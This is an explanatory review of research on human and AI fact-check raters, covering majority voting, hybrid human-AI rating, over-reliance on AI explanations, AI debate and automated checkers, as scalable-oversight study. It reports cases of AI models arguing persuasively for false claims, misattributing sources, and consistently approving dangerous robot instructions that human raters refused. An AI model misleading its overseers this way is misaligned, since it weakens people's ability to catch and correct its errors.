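A common remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority verdict. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work. Each rater must do better than chance, and their errors must not be strongly correlated. If three independent raters are each right with probability p, then

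P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three raters judge independently and each is right 80 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is right 89.6 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 40 per cent chance of spotting an error, the majority spots it just 35.2 per cent of the time. Hosking and colleagues used the most common verdict among crowd workers' error labels, so their results may omit some errors that a minority noticed.

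Shared mistakes limit how much voting can improve accuracy, even when raters are usually right. Suppose that on one claim in ten, every rater makes the same mistake because a wrong page comes first in their search results. On the other claims, each is right 89 per cent of the time, so each rater's overall accuracy is still 80 per cent.

| Number of raters | Accuracy with independent mistakes | Accuracy with some shared mistakes |
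|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Very many | Close to 100% | Close to 90% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule. As more raters vote, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that some shared cause makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. In this example, that probability is 10 per cent. The paper also estimates how many independent raters a group of n is worth, measured by how much its vote share varies:

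effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

Here γ is the correlation between one rater being right and another being right, which is about 0.44 in the example. Five raters are then equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more raters can never raise that number above 2.25.

The way developers choose raters can lead both groups to make the same mistakes. Menick and colleagues kept only raters who agreed with the researchers on at least 85 per cent of a set of test comparisons. This removes careless raters, but it may also favour people who share the researchers' blind spots.

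Wilde and colleagues have a senior expert settle disagreements between raters instead of taking a vote, which can help when a minority has noticed something the others missed. But the expert sees only the claims that raters disagree on. If all the raters had found the bixonimania preprints and none had read far enough to notice the jokes, the claim would have been accepted as true without the expert's review.

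## Does help from an AI make human raters more accurate?

AI help can make raters more accurate, but the benefit depends on which sentences they check and what the AI shows them. In a large Google DeepMind study, the best results came from using an AI checker's verdicts on sentences where its confidence was high and sending the rest to people, who saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they often repeated its mistakes. Once raters had more practice, the evidence no longer made a measurable difference.

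Jain and colleagues combined two ways of using AI. Rater assistance gives a human rater search results, evidence, reasoning or verdicts produced by an AI. Hybridisation uses the AI's rating on some items and the human's on others. In a blog post introducing the project, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe the aim of both as complementarity, which means that people and AI judge better together than either does alone.

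### The sentences and the AI checker

The test set contains 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters saw the user's question and the full answer but judged only one sentence, such as a statement that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae.

Three people trained in fact-checking marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the gold label against which the study scores everyone else. The researchers dropped any sentence that one of the three thought contained nothing to check.

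The ordinary raters came from Prolific, a website where people do paid tasks. They could search the web. They could also label a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", but the study counted both labels as "inaccurate". It counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

The AI checker is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that trained on fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into factual claims.
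2. Search the web repeatedly for text that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotes.
4. Explain, citing the quotes, whether each claim is accurate.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the sentence, which passes only if all its claims do.

In one example, the checker assesses whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It first confirms that they contain the vitamin. It then finds that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries provides 58.8 mg, so it also accepts that they are a good source.

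The checker goes through these steps 50 times for every sentence. A program discards attempts that break the rules, for instance by altering a quote, which leaves about 33 on average. The most common verdict among them becomes the AI's rating, and its confidence is

confidence = attempts that gave the most common verdict / all valid attempts

If 33 attempts split 20 to 13, the confidence is 0.61, and if they split 21 to 12, it is 0.64. The lowest possible value is 0.5 because the checker gave only two verdicts on this test set. Confidence was a fairly good guide to accuracy, but it only measures how consistently the same model reaches the same conclusion. In spring 2024, the checker might have found the same fake preprints in all 50 attempts to check a sentence about bixonimania, and concluded each time that the disease was real.

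### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

In the first round, 475 people rated the sentences without help, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1 per cent of the time and majority votes 80.6 per cent. (An appendix gives 84.7 per cent for the majority vote.) The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, so replacing it with unaided raters would have lowered accuracy.

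The AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low, so Jain and colleagues kept its rating only when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the human raters' majority vote. They used the vote for 280 sentences, or about 15 per cent. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time.

The table shows how this changes the total. The last row uses a later round in which people saw evidence from the AI. The counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

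| Who rates the 280 doubtful sentences | Right among the 280 | Right among the other 1,638, all rated by the AI | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 169 (60.5%) | 1,513 | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| People without help, majority vote | 200 (71.3%) | 1,513 | 1,713 (89.3%) |
| People with evidence, majority vote | 237 (84.5%) | 1,513 | 1,750 (91.3%) |

Unaided people added about 30 correct ratings, a small gain that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). This approach needs far less human work than having people rate everything.

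Even if people had rated all 280 doubtful sentences correctly, the overall accuracy would have been about 93.5 per cent. The AI made about 111 errors on those sentences, but it made about 125 more on sentences it was confident about, which no human checks. To catch those errors, a developer would need a warning sign other than disagreement among the AI's own attempts.

### Ten ways of showing the AI's work

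The next question was whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. It was less accurate than people on these sentences, so its help could easily have made people less accurate.

Jain and colleagues split raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. Raters who saw evidence also saw the search results. Raters who saw the AI's confidence saw it as both a word and a percentage, such as "low (65%)". All nine assisted groups saw a warning that the information could be misleading.

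The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings on the 280 sentences. "No clear change" means the researchers could not statistically distinguish the result from the unaided group's.

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
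| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3%, better | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Overall verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Evidence and reasoning | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, better | Worse |
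| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No clear change | 84%, better | Worse |
| Two opposing cases (debate) | 64.9%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

(One figure caption in the paper puts the unaided group at 69.3 per cent, but 67.3 fits the other results.)

The last two columns separate two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. The researchers measured it by whether raters did worse than unaided people on sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong. Under-reliance means ignoring the AI when it is right. They measured this by how often raters still answered wrongly in those cases. Every group showed some under-reliance, because none came close to 100 per cent accuracy when the AI was right.

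Reasoning with verdicts produced the most accurate ratings when the AI was right and the worst over-reliance when it was wrong. The overall score of 69.8 per cent implies that this group was right only about 45 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5 per cent for people working alone. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out:

0.605 × (86 − 71.3) + 0.395 × (45 − 61.5) ≈ 8.9 − 6.5 = +2.4 points

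Evidence alone gave a smaller gain when the AI was right, but there was no loss to set against it:

0.605 × (79.3 − 71.3) + 0.395 × (64.0 − 61.5) ≈ 4.8 + 1.0 = +5.8 points

This is probably because the AI can find useful pages and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Raters who also see its finished argument can accept that conclusion instead of deciding for themselves what the quotes show, as they must when they see only the quotes. Search results without selected quotes didn't help, even though raters who saw them took the longest, so the AI's choice of quotes itself seems to have helped.

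In the debate condition, raters saw two complete fact-checks side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Neither included a rebuttal of the other. Raters did about as well as unaided people whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, so the debate avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy. Raters may have ignored the debate because it contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The AI also had no training in arguing for a chosen side, so this was a weak test of debate as a method.

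### When an explanation is convincing but wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had already found a similar trade-off. They asked 80 crowd workers, in five groups of 16, to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim, judged whether the claim was true and explained why. Its judgements were right 78 per cent of the time.

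| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

People did worse than chance when the explanation was wrong. Overall, they were about equally accurate with explanations (74 per cent) and passages (73 per cent), but took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. A developer who looked only at average accuracy and speed would choose the explanations and miss that people over-rely on them.

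Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim reduced over-reliance, but ChatGPT could argue well for a falsehood. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for wins, with 2,326. ChatGPT repeated the ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia when asked to defend the claim, and some people believed this even though ChatGPT correctly put him fifth when asked to refute it.

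These results also suggest when a developer should show an explanation. If a is the share of claims on which the AI is right, people are equally accurate with explanations and with passages when

87a + 35(1 − a) = 79a + 54(1 − a)

which gives a ≈ 0.70. The same calculation for Jain and colleagues, comparing evidence alone with evidence, reasoning and verdicts, gives about 0.74. Below these values, evidence alone is better. On the 280 doubtful sentences the AI was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, so it makes sense that evidence alone did best there. On the full set, where the AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, showing verdicts might well have helped people more, but the AI was still more accurate than the people it assisted.

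The break-even point will vary with the raters and the material. Even when AI help raises average accuracy, raters who follow the same AI verdict share its mistakes, which a majority vote can't correct.

People sometimes reject a wrong explanation because it contradicts itself. In Si and colleagues' study, self-contradiction accounted for about 41 per cent of the cases in which people who saw only an explanation rejected a wrong one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in an experiment with 308 people. One AI answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. People relied less on answers like this than on wrong answers with consistent explanations. As models contradict themselves less often, raters will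 have fewer such warnings.

The 12 questions in that experiment were hard enough that most people got them wrong without help. When the AI's answer was wrong, people were right 21.8 per cent of the time if they saw only the answer. Adding an explanation lowered this to 17.2 per cent, while adding links to sources raised it to 31.8 per cent. With both, they were right 23.1 per cent of the time. People clicked on a link in only about a quarter of cases, so part of the effect may have come from seeing which sites the AI cited.

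An AI's verdict may mislead people even without a good argument to support it. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong labels from a language model misled crowd workers, although the workers reported less confidence in these mistakes.

In a newer and more encouraging experiment, explanations didn't clearly increase over-reliance on an AI when people could easily check the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdict on each of eight claims, along with its level of certainty and two documents they could open on the same screen. People who also saw an explanation of the verdict accepted wrong verdicts 39 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and 36 per cent for those who saw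 neither. These differences could easily be due to chance.

That seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind result, where people over-relied on verdicts and reasoning even though the evidence was on the screen, but the tasks differed. Warren and colleagues asked people whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, so anyone in doubt had a safe option. Jain and colleagues discouraged people from skipping a sentence and scored them on accuracy. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, explanations also made people less likely to open every document. Without an explanation, 83 per cent did so, compared with 55 to 57 per cent with one. A rater in a hurry may therefore treat the explanation as a replacement for the evidence.

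### Does the benefit last?

After the ten-group experiment, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with about 6.4 raters per sentence, enough for a majority vote. On the 280 doubtful sentences, individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time and majority votes 84.5 per cent. Using these votes raised the hybrid's overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent.

That figure is the study's best, but its two-point lead over unaided hybridisation combines the effects of evidence and experience. The unaided result, 89.3 per cent, came from the first round, before most raters had practised the task, whereas anyone who had taken part earlier could join the later round.

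The last round gives a fairer comparison because it tested unaided and assisted raters at the same time. By then, unaided individuals were right on 82.7 per cent of the full set, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. The table shows the effect of three displays on majority votes in the hybrid system.

| What practised raters saw | Hybrid accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
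| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Hybridisation still beat the AI's 87.7 per cent in every case, but evidence added almost nothing. On the 280 sentences, the fullest display reduced the accuracy of individual ratings from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004).

Jain and colleagues conclude that assistance has to change as raters improve. Practised raters may have become good at finding the same evidence themselves. Or the original benefit may have been partly luck. The evidence display was the only one of nine to beat unaided rating overall (p = 0.023). If no display had any effect and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about 19 per cent.

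A side experiment on pay did not show clearly whether evidence makes raters more accurate. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 per cent of their ratings were correct. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw evidence scored 72.4 per cent on the doubtful sentences and those without help scored 68.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who saw evidence scored higher in every direct comparison, but the result was clear only for less practised raters who were not offered a bonus.

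The bonus seemed to make unaided people more careful with hard sentences. Their accuracy on sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4 to 67.1 per cent, though their overall score hardly changed. Even with the bonus, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

Unaided raters improved by 7.6 points on the full set between the first and last rounds, which is more than any display added on the doubtful sentences. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Even so, a developer might gain more from keeping and training good raters than from adding an AI assistant.

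### How far the results reach

The study covers one fairly narrow task. Raters judged single sentences from answers that are now about three years old, so the results don't show how well people would judge a long report, or compare two answers as they do in preference training. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Jain led, reports much less success with other forms of assistance and hybridisation on eight datasets. The AI checker is also old by current standards, and people might outperform a stronger one on fewer sentences.

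The raters were crowd workers whom the researchers had not selected for fact-checking skill. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Sophie Bridgers described the arrangement as a sandwich, with the AI between raters who are worse at fact-checking and experts who are better and provide the reference answers. Professional fact-checkers might gain less from the evidence, as the practised raters did, or they might use it better.

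Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which tends to overstate the gain. The threshold worked again with new human ratings in the last round, but the sentences and the AI's ratings were the same. A developer would need to test the threshold on new sentences to find out how well it works beyond this set.

Their measure of over-reliance is also limited, because it divides sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right. The evidence behind a wrong verdict may still have been good, and they acknowledge that this could explain why evidence didn't hurt raters' accuracy. A harder test would use misleading evidence, such as quotes from the fake bixonimania preprints.

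The gold labels set a further limit, because people made them too, and even specialists can miss a lot. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level researchers to check claims in AI-written reports on the researchers' own subjects. The team hid some claims with known answers among the rest, and four in five of these contained a planted error. The specialists judged only 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly.

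The specialists were much more accurate when AI systems challenged their labels. Each time a system disagreed with a label, it had to give a verdict and reasons, and the specialist decided which case was stronger. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9 per cent. Some of that gain may have come from looking at the claims again, but the result suggests that experts can benefit from seeing an AI's reasoning when the AI is strong and they have a reasoned judgement to compare it with.

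Checking a sentence about strawberries is much easier than checking a research report, so the gold labels for the Gemini sentences are probably far more accurate than 60.8 per cent. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of them and found them very accurate. Any remaining errors could still favour the human raters, who may miss the same things as the people who wrote the labels. If the AI flagged a mistake that all three experts had missed, its answer would count as wrong. The difference between 89.3 and 91.3 per cent is about 38 sentences, so even a 2 per cent error rate in the gold labels could matter.

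## Do the gains from assisted rating hold up in other tasks?

So far, the gains have mostly not held up in other tasks. Researchers have tried other kinds of AI help on tasks ranging from trivia to detecting deception, and people with help usually did no better than the AI alone. Debate looks more promising. In two experiments, people judged factual claims more accurately after a debate between two AI systems, but not after advice from a single system. In both experiments, though, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

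### What people and AI could gain from each other

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. Three people rated each item without help, three with one kind of AI help and three with another. Only some of the items test facts. CulturalBench has questions about customs around the world, and FACTS has obscure questions that require a web search. In other datasets, raters decide whether an AI's message is deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which of two replies a user preferred. The researchers looked for tasks on which a test model scored below 70 per cent, so their results apply to work that is hard for AI.

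They compare the raters' most common answer with the AI's, using two measures:

opportunity = share of items that people get right and the AI gets wrong

risk = share of items that people get wrong and the AI gets right

Opportunity is the most a developer could gain by replacing some of the AI's answers with people's, and risk is the most it could lose. People without help were right on 62.5 per cent of items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3 per cent. The opportunity was 12.7 per cent and the risk 15.5 per cent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore be right on

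65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 per cent

of the items. On the other 22 per cent, both were wrong.

Pairing Sonnet with a second AI model would help less than pairing it with people. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate than the unaided raters, but it shared more of Sonnet's mistakes. If the correct answer were always chosen whenever either member of a pair gave it, the two models together would reach 74.9 per cent accuracy on the items set aside for testing, compared with 78 to 79 per cent for either model paired with people.

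### Help that spreads the AI's mistakes

One kind of help showed raters Sonnet's three most likely answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, to help raters notice when its top answer was wrong. In the other kind, Gemini split the task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters filled in the rest and could change Gemini's answers.

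The table compares people with and without help. The AI counts as "wrong" if the answer it gave when working alone was wrong, though raters sometimes saw a different answer.

| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
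| Opportunity | 12.7% → about 7% | 13.2% → about 8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Human ratings would have been over a third less useful to a developer who wanted them as a check on the AI.

When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time on the deception task and 16 per cent on the task about preferred replies. Subtasks often left people little to do. On CulturalBench, for example, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of them.

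The candidate answers lowered accuracy most on FACTS, by 26.3 points. The AI that produced the help had no web search, although the models did when Shi and colleagues tested them alone on FACTS and CulturalBench. Raters therefore saw three guesses made without web search for questions that needed it, and the list may have discouraged them from searching.

Subtask answers could mislead raters even when the AI had the right final answer. The answer to one FACTS question is a Danish director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a certain Danish film producer. Gemini correctly identified Nicolas Winding Refn, but the three assisted raters saw only its answers to the subtasks. Each started from a different man whom Gemini had suggested as the producer and reached a different wrong director. One of the three unaided raters found Refn after nearly ten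 minutes.

Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently. People did badly on these questions by themselves and the AI did much better, so following it made their answers more accurate.

### Why it is hard to know whom to believe

Hybridisation achieved almost none of the possible gain. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing, and for each one used the selection rule that performed best on the test items. Even with that advantage, the results averaged 0.3 points below using only the people or only the AI, whichever was better in each case.

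A selection rule needs some sign that the AI is wrong, and the AI's confidence was a weak sign. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right answer had the higher stated confidence about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement among the human raters was a poorer guide to their own accuracy, at 64 per cent. With Gemini, one learned rule always chose the AI, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

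Confidence was least useful for the safety tasks. Sonnet sometimes approved a dangerous instruction to a robot in all five attempts, while the human raters correctly refused it. A rule based on consistency kept Sonnet's answers in these cases and lost 39 such corrections.

The three groups of raters came from separate recruitment rounds, and the records don't show random assignment, so differences between the groups may not be effects of the help. Most of the instructions also didn't say whether raters could search the web. Each kind of help came from a different model, so it's impossible to separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The study also didn't test evidence without a verdict, the display that had worked best at Google DeepMind and that Shi and colleagues call a promising place to start.

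An early error they report shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. Ratings left over from an earlier round gave the unaided group about seven votes per FACTS question, while the assisted groups had about three. Larger groups vote more accurately, and the difference in group size alone reversed the apparent effect of assistance.

### Deferring to the AI and ignoring it

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggest that part of the gain came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy can outperform both the person and the model without anyone checking the model's answers.

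Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share a of questions of every kind. The strategy then gives

team accuracy = k + (1 − k) × a

gain over the model = k × (1 − a)

If k is 20 per cent and a is 70 per cent, the team is right 76 per cent of the time, six points more than the model alone. If the model's accuracy rises to 98 per cent, the gain shrinks to 0.4 points. The person never spots an error in an unfamiliar subject, though developers need raters to do this as models improve.

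The evidence for this explanation is indirect. On questions from MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, people did best when they didn't talk to the model. Each further message was associated with about 7 per cent lower odds of a right answer, though harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The pattern didn't appear on questions about long stories that people had no time to read, where they could rarely have known the answer in advance.

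Recchia and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. This group was right 73 per cent of the time and the other group 74 per cent, so neither was more accurate than GPT-4 alone.

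People's own research even made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Many who found no evidence against an answer took that as support for it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Specialists reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39 per cent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

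People can also give the AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 people to judge statements based on Wikipedia as true or false. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements marked 70 per cent were true. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

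If the estimate is x, a person who just follows it is right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At an estimate of 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, 12 percentage points more than if they had just followed it. When the estimate was below 33 or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tested a system in which the AI decides the statements with estimates in those ranges and people decide the rest. The table shows the results from a second group of people, with GPT-4o alone for comparison.

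| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | No estimate | 68.9% |
| People | GPT-4o's estimate | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | – | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people | No estimate for each statement | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people | GPT-4o's estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the work helped, but showing people the estimate for their share made no measurable difference. An estimate close to 50 per cent gives a person very little information.

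The AI's estimates also reduced people's effort. In the first group, people spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain it was true than when its estimate was 50 per cent. This seems to have done little harm to their accuracy. People's overconfidence in their own findings mattered more, since statements they called definitely false were true 29 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1.

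These people underused the AI, whereas Shi and colleagues' raters repeated its mistakes. The form of the help may explain some of this difference, since a bare number is easier to dismiss than an answer with reasons. Both problems can also occur together. With candidate answers, individual raters were right on only 73.6 per cent of the items that Sonnet had got right, so they rejected many good answers as well as accepting bad ones.

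### Critiques, and corrections from the expert

An AI can also write a critique, which points out possible errors in an answer and leaves the rater to decide whether they matter. The best-known example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2024 to find bugs in code. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, people performed better with CriticGPT than without it, but no better than CriticGPT alone. A bug is also easier to confirm than a factual error, because a programmer can run the code.

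In Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues' *Co-FactChecker* (2026), a reasoning model searches for evidence, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. A human fact-checker then criticises the model's work in ordinary language, and a separate program turns each comment into an edit that deletes a step, corrects it or adds general guidance. The model continues from the edited reasoning to a new verdict. In one example, the model had treated a ban on assault weapons as a ban on all guns and relied on an inauthentic source.

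In a normal chat, the faulty reasoning would stay in the conversation and could keep influencing the model, and models often ignore part of what a user tells them. Sahnan and colleagues report that editing beat both conversation and fully automatic checking in their automatic tests, and that human evaluators preferred it to conversation. But in the automatic tests, another model played the expert and could see the published fact-check, so the results show that the system can use good corrections but not that people will notice what needs correcting.

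### Debate between two AI systems

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a lie will be harder to defend than to expose. For example, a debater arguing in spring 2024 that bixonimania was fake would have had good reason to read the preprints about it to the end and quote their jokes.

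Early results on debate were mixed, according to the review in Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Short debates didn't help people answer questions about long stories. Later debates worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debate without rebuttals also showed no benefit in a Google DeepMind test.

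In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistance on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged a claim, discussed it for three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, and judged it again. People could question the AI systems, which could cite reference sources.

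| Group | Before → after debate | Before → after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over the adviser was clear for people with mainstream views but could be due to chance for the sceptics.

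Carro and colleagues tested claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a session with one adviser. The percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be due to chance. The rise within the debate group is better evidence (p = 0.028), though 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

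Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Confidence was a useful signal, since judgements made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence were right 75 per cent of the time, though they were only about a quarter of the total. Weaker AI models acting as judges didn't gain from debate in most settings.

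### When help has worked

Debate's advantage depends heavily on how good the alternative is. In both experiments, the single adviser argued for an assigned answer that was right about half the time, and an actual AI adviser would normally argue for the answer it considers most likely. Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough correction. People ended up right in about 84 per cent of sessions in which the adviser was right and 37 per cent of those in which it was wrong. If an adviser is right on a share a of claims, and people respond to it in the same way, it matches debate when

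84a + 37(1 − a) = 70.1

which gives a ≈ 0.70. An adviser that is right more often than that would help people more than debate did. The break-even points for showing people explanations or verdicts instead of evidence alone were similar. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which debate or a similar method had helped human judges more than a leading model arguing for its own answer.

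Showing people both sides, or the evidence alone, therefore makes most sense for claims the AI often gets wrong. A developer can identify those claims only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Its confidence was a reasonably good guide to its errors on short factual statements. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, sending people only the statements the AI was unsure about raised accuracy by 1.6 points over the AI alone, the same gain that Google DeepMind found. Confidence was a poor guide for deception and unsafe instructions, where the AI was often consistently wrong.

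Help has also worked better when it gave raters information they lacked and could check, as quotes from web pages and debaters with access to a hidden text did. Sonnet's guesses from memory on FACTS and most of GPT-4's research questions did not provide such information.

Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for their own judgement before showing them any help, but this may not be enough to stop wrong advice from misleading them. Everyone in Rahman and colleagues' experiment answered first, yet among people who started with the right answer and whose adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3 per cent still had the right answer at the end. The specialists in *DeepFact* did better in that position, but their knowledge of the subject may have helped more than answering first.

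Better models leave less for human raters to add on tasks like these. Agarwal and colleagues used their participants' earlier behaviour to predict the results of combining people with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, Sol alone classified 86.4 per cent of the statements correctly. They predicted that accuracy would rise to 86.7 per cent if people judged the 13.9 per cent of statements on which Sol was least certain, but fall to 83.0 per cent if people judged every statement while seeing Sol's estimate. They also checked 20 of the statements on which Sol disagreed with the reference answer, and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

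## What do published scores of factual accuracy measure?

A published score may count right answers to short questions or unsupported claims in long answers, and it may or may not treat a wrong guess as worse than "I don't know". These choices can change which model ranks first. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 gives the most right answers on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. But when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it responds "I don't know".

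Scores for long answers usually also depend on an AI rater, and the rater's own mistakes become part of the result.

### How an AI rater checks a long answer

Checking long answers by hand is slow. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduate students took around ten hours to check ten answers to research questions. An AI rater follows much the same steps as a person, from splitting the answer into claims to counting those that fail.

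The best-known early version is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 with a set of questions called LongFact. For each claim, a model writes a Google query, reads the short snippets returned and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. Fan and colleagues think this works well for facts that an encyclopedia would contain. But SAFE can reject a true claim because a snippet may leave out the table or footnote that proves it, and it can accept a false claim because a snippet is ambiguous.

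Their own rater opens the sources:

1. Extract the claims that come with a citation, and pick up to five at random from each answer.
2. Search the web for evidence. A model writes each query, receives five possible sources and stops when it has enough evidence, after five rounds at most.
3. Open the most promising sources, including PDFs, and keep up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant passages.
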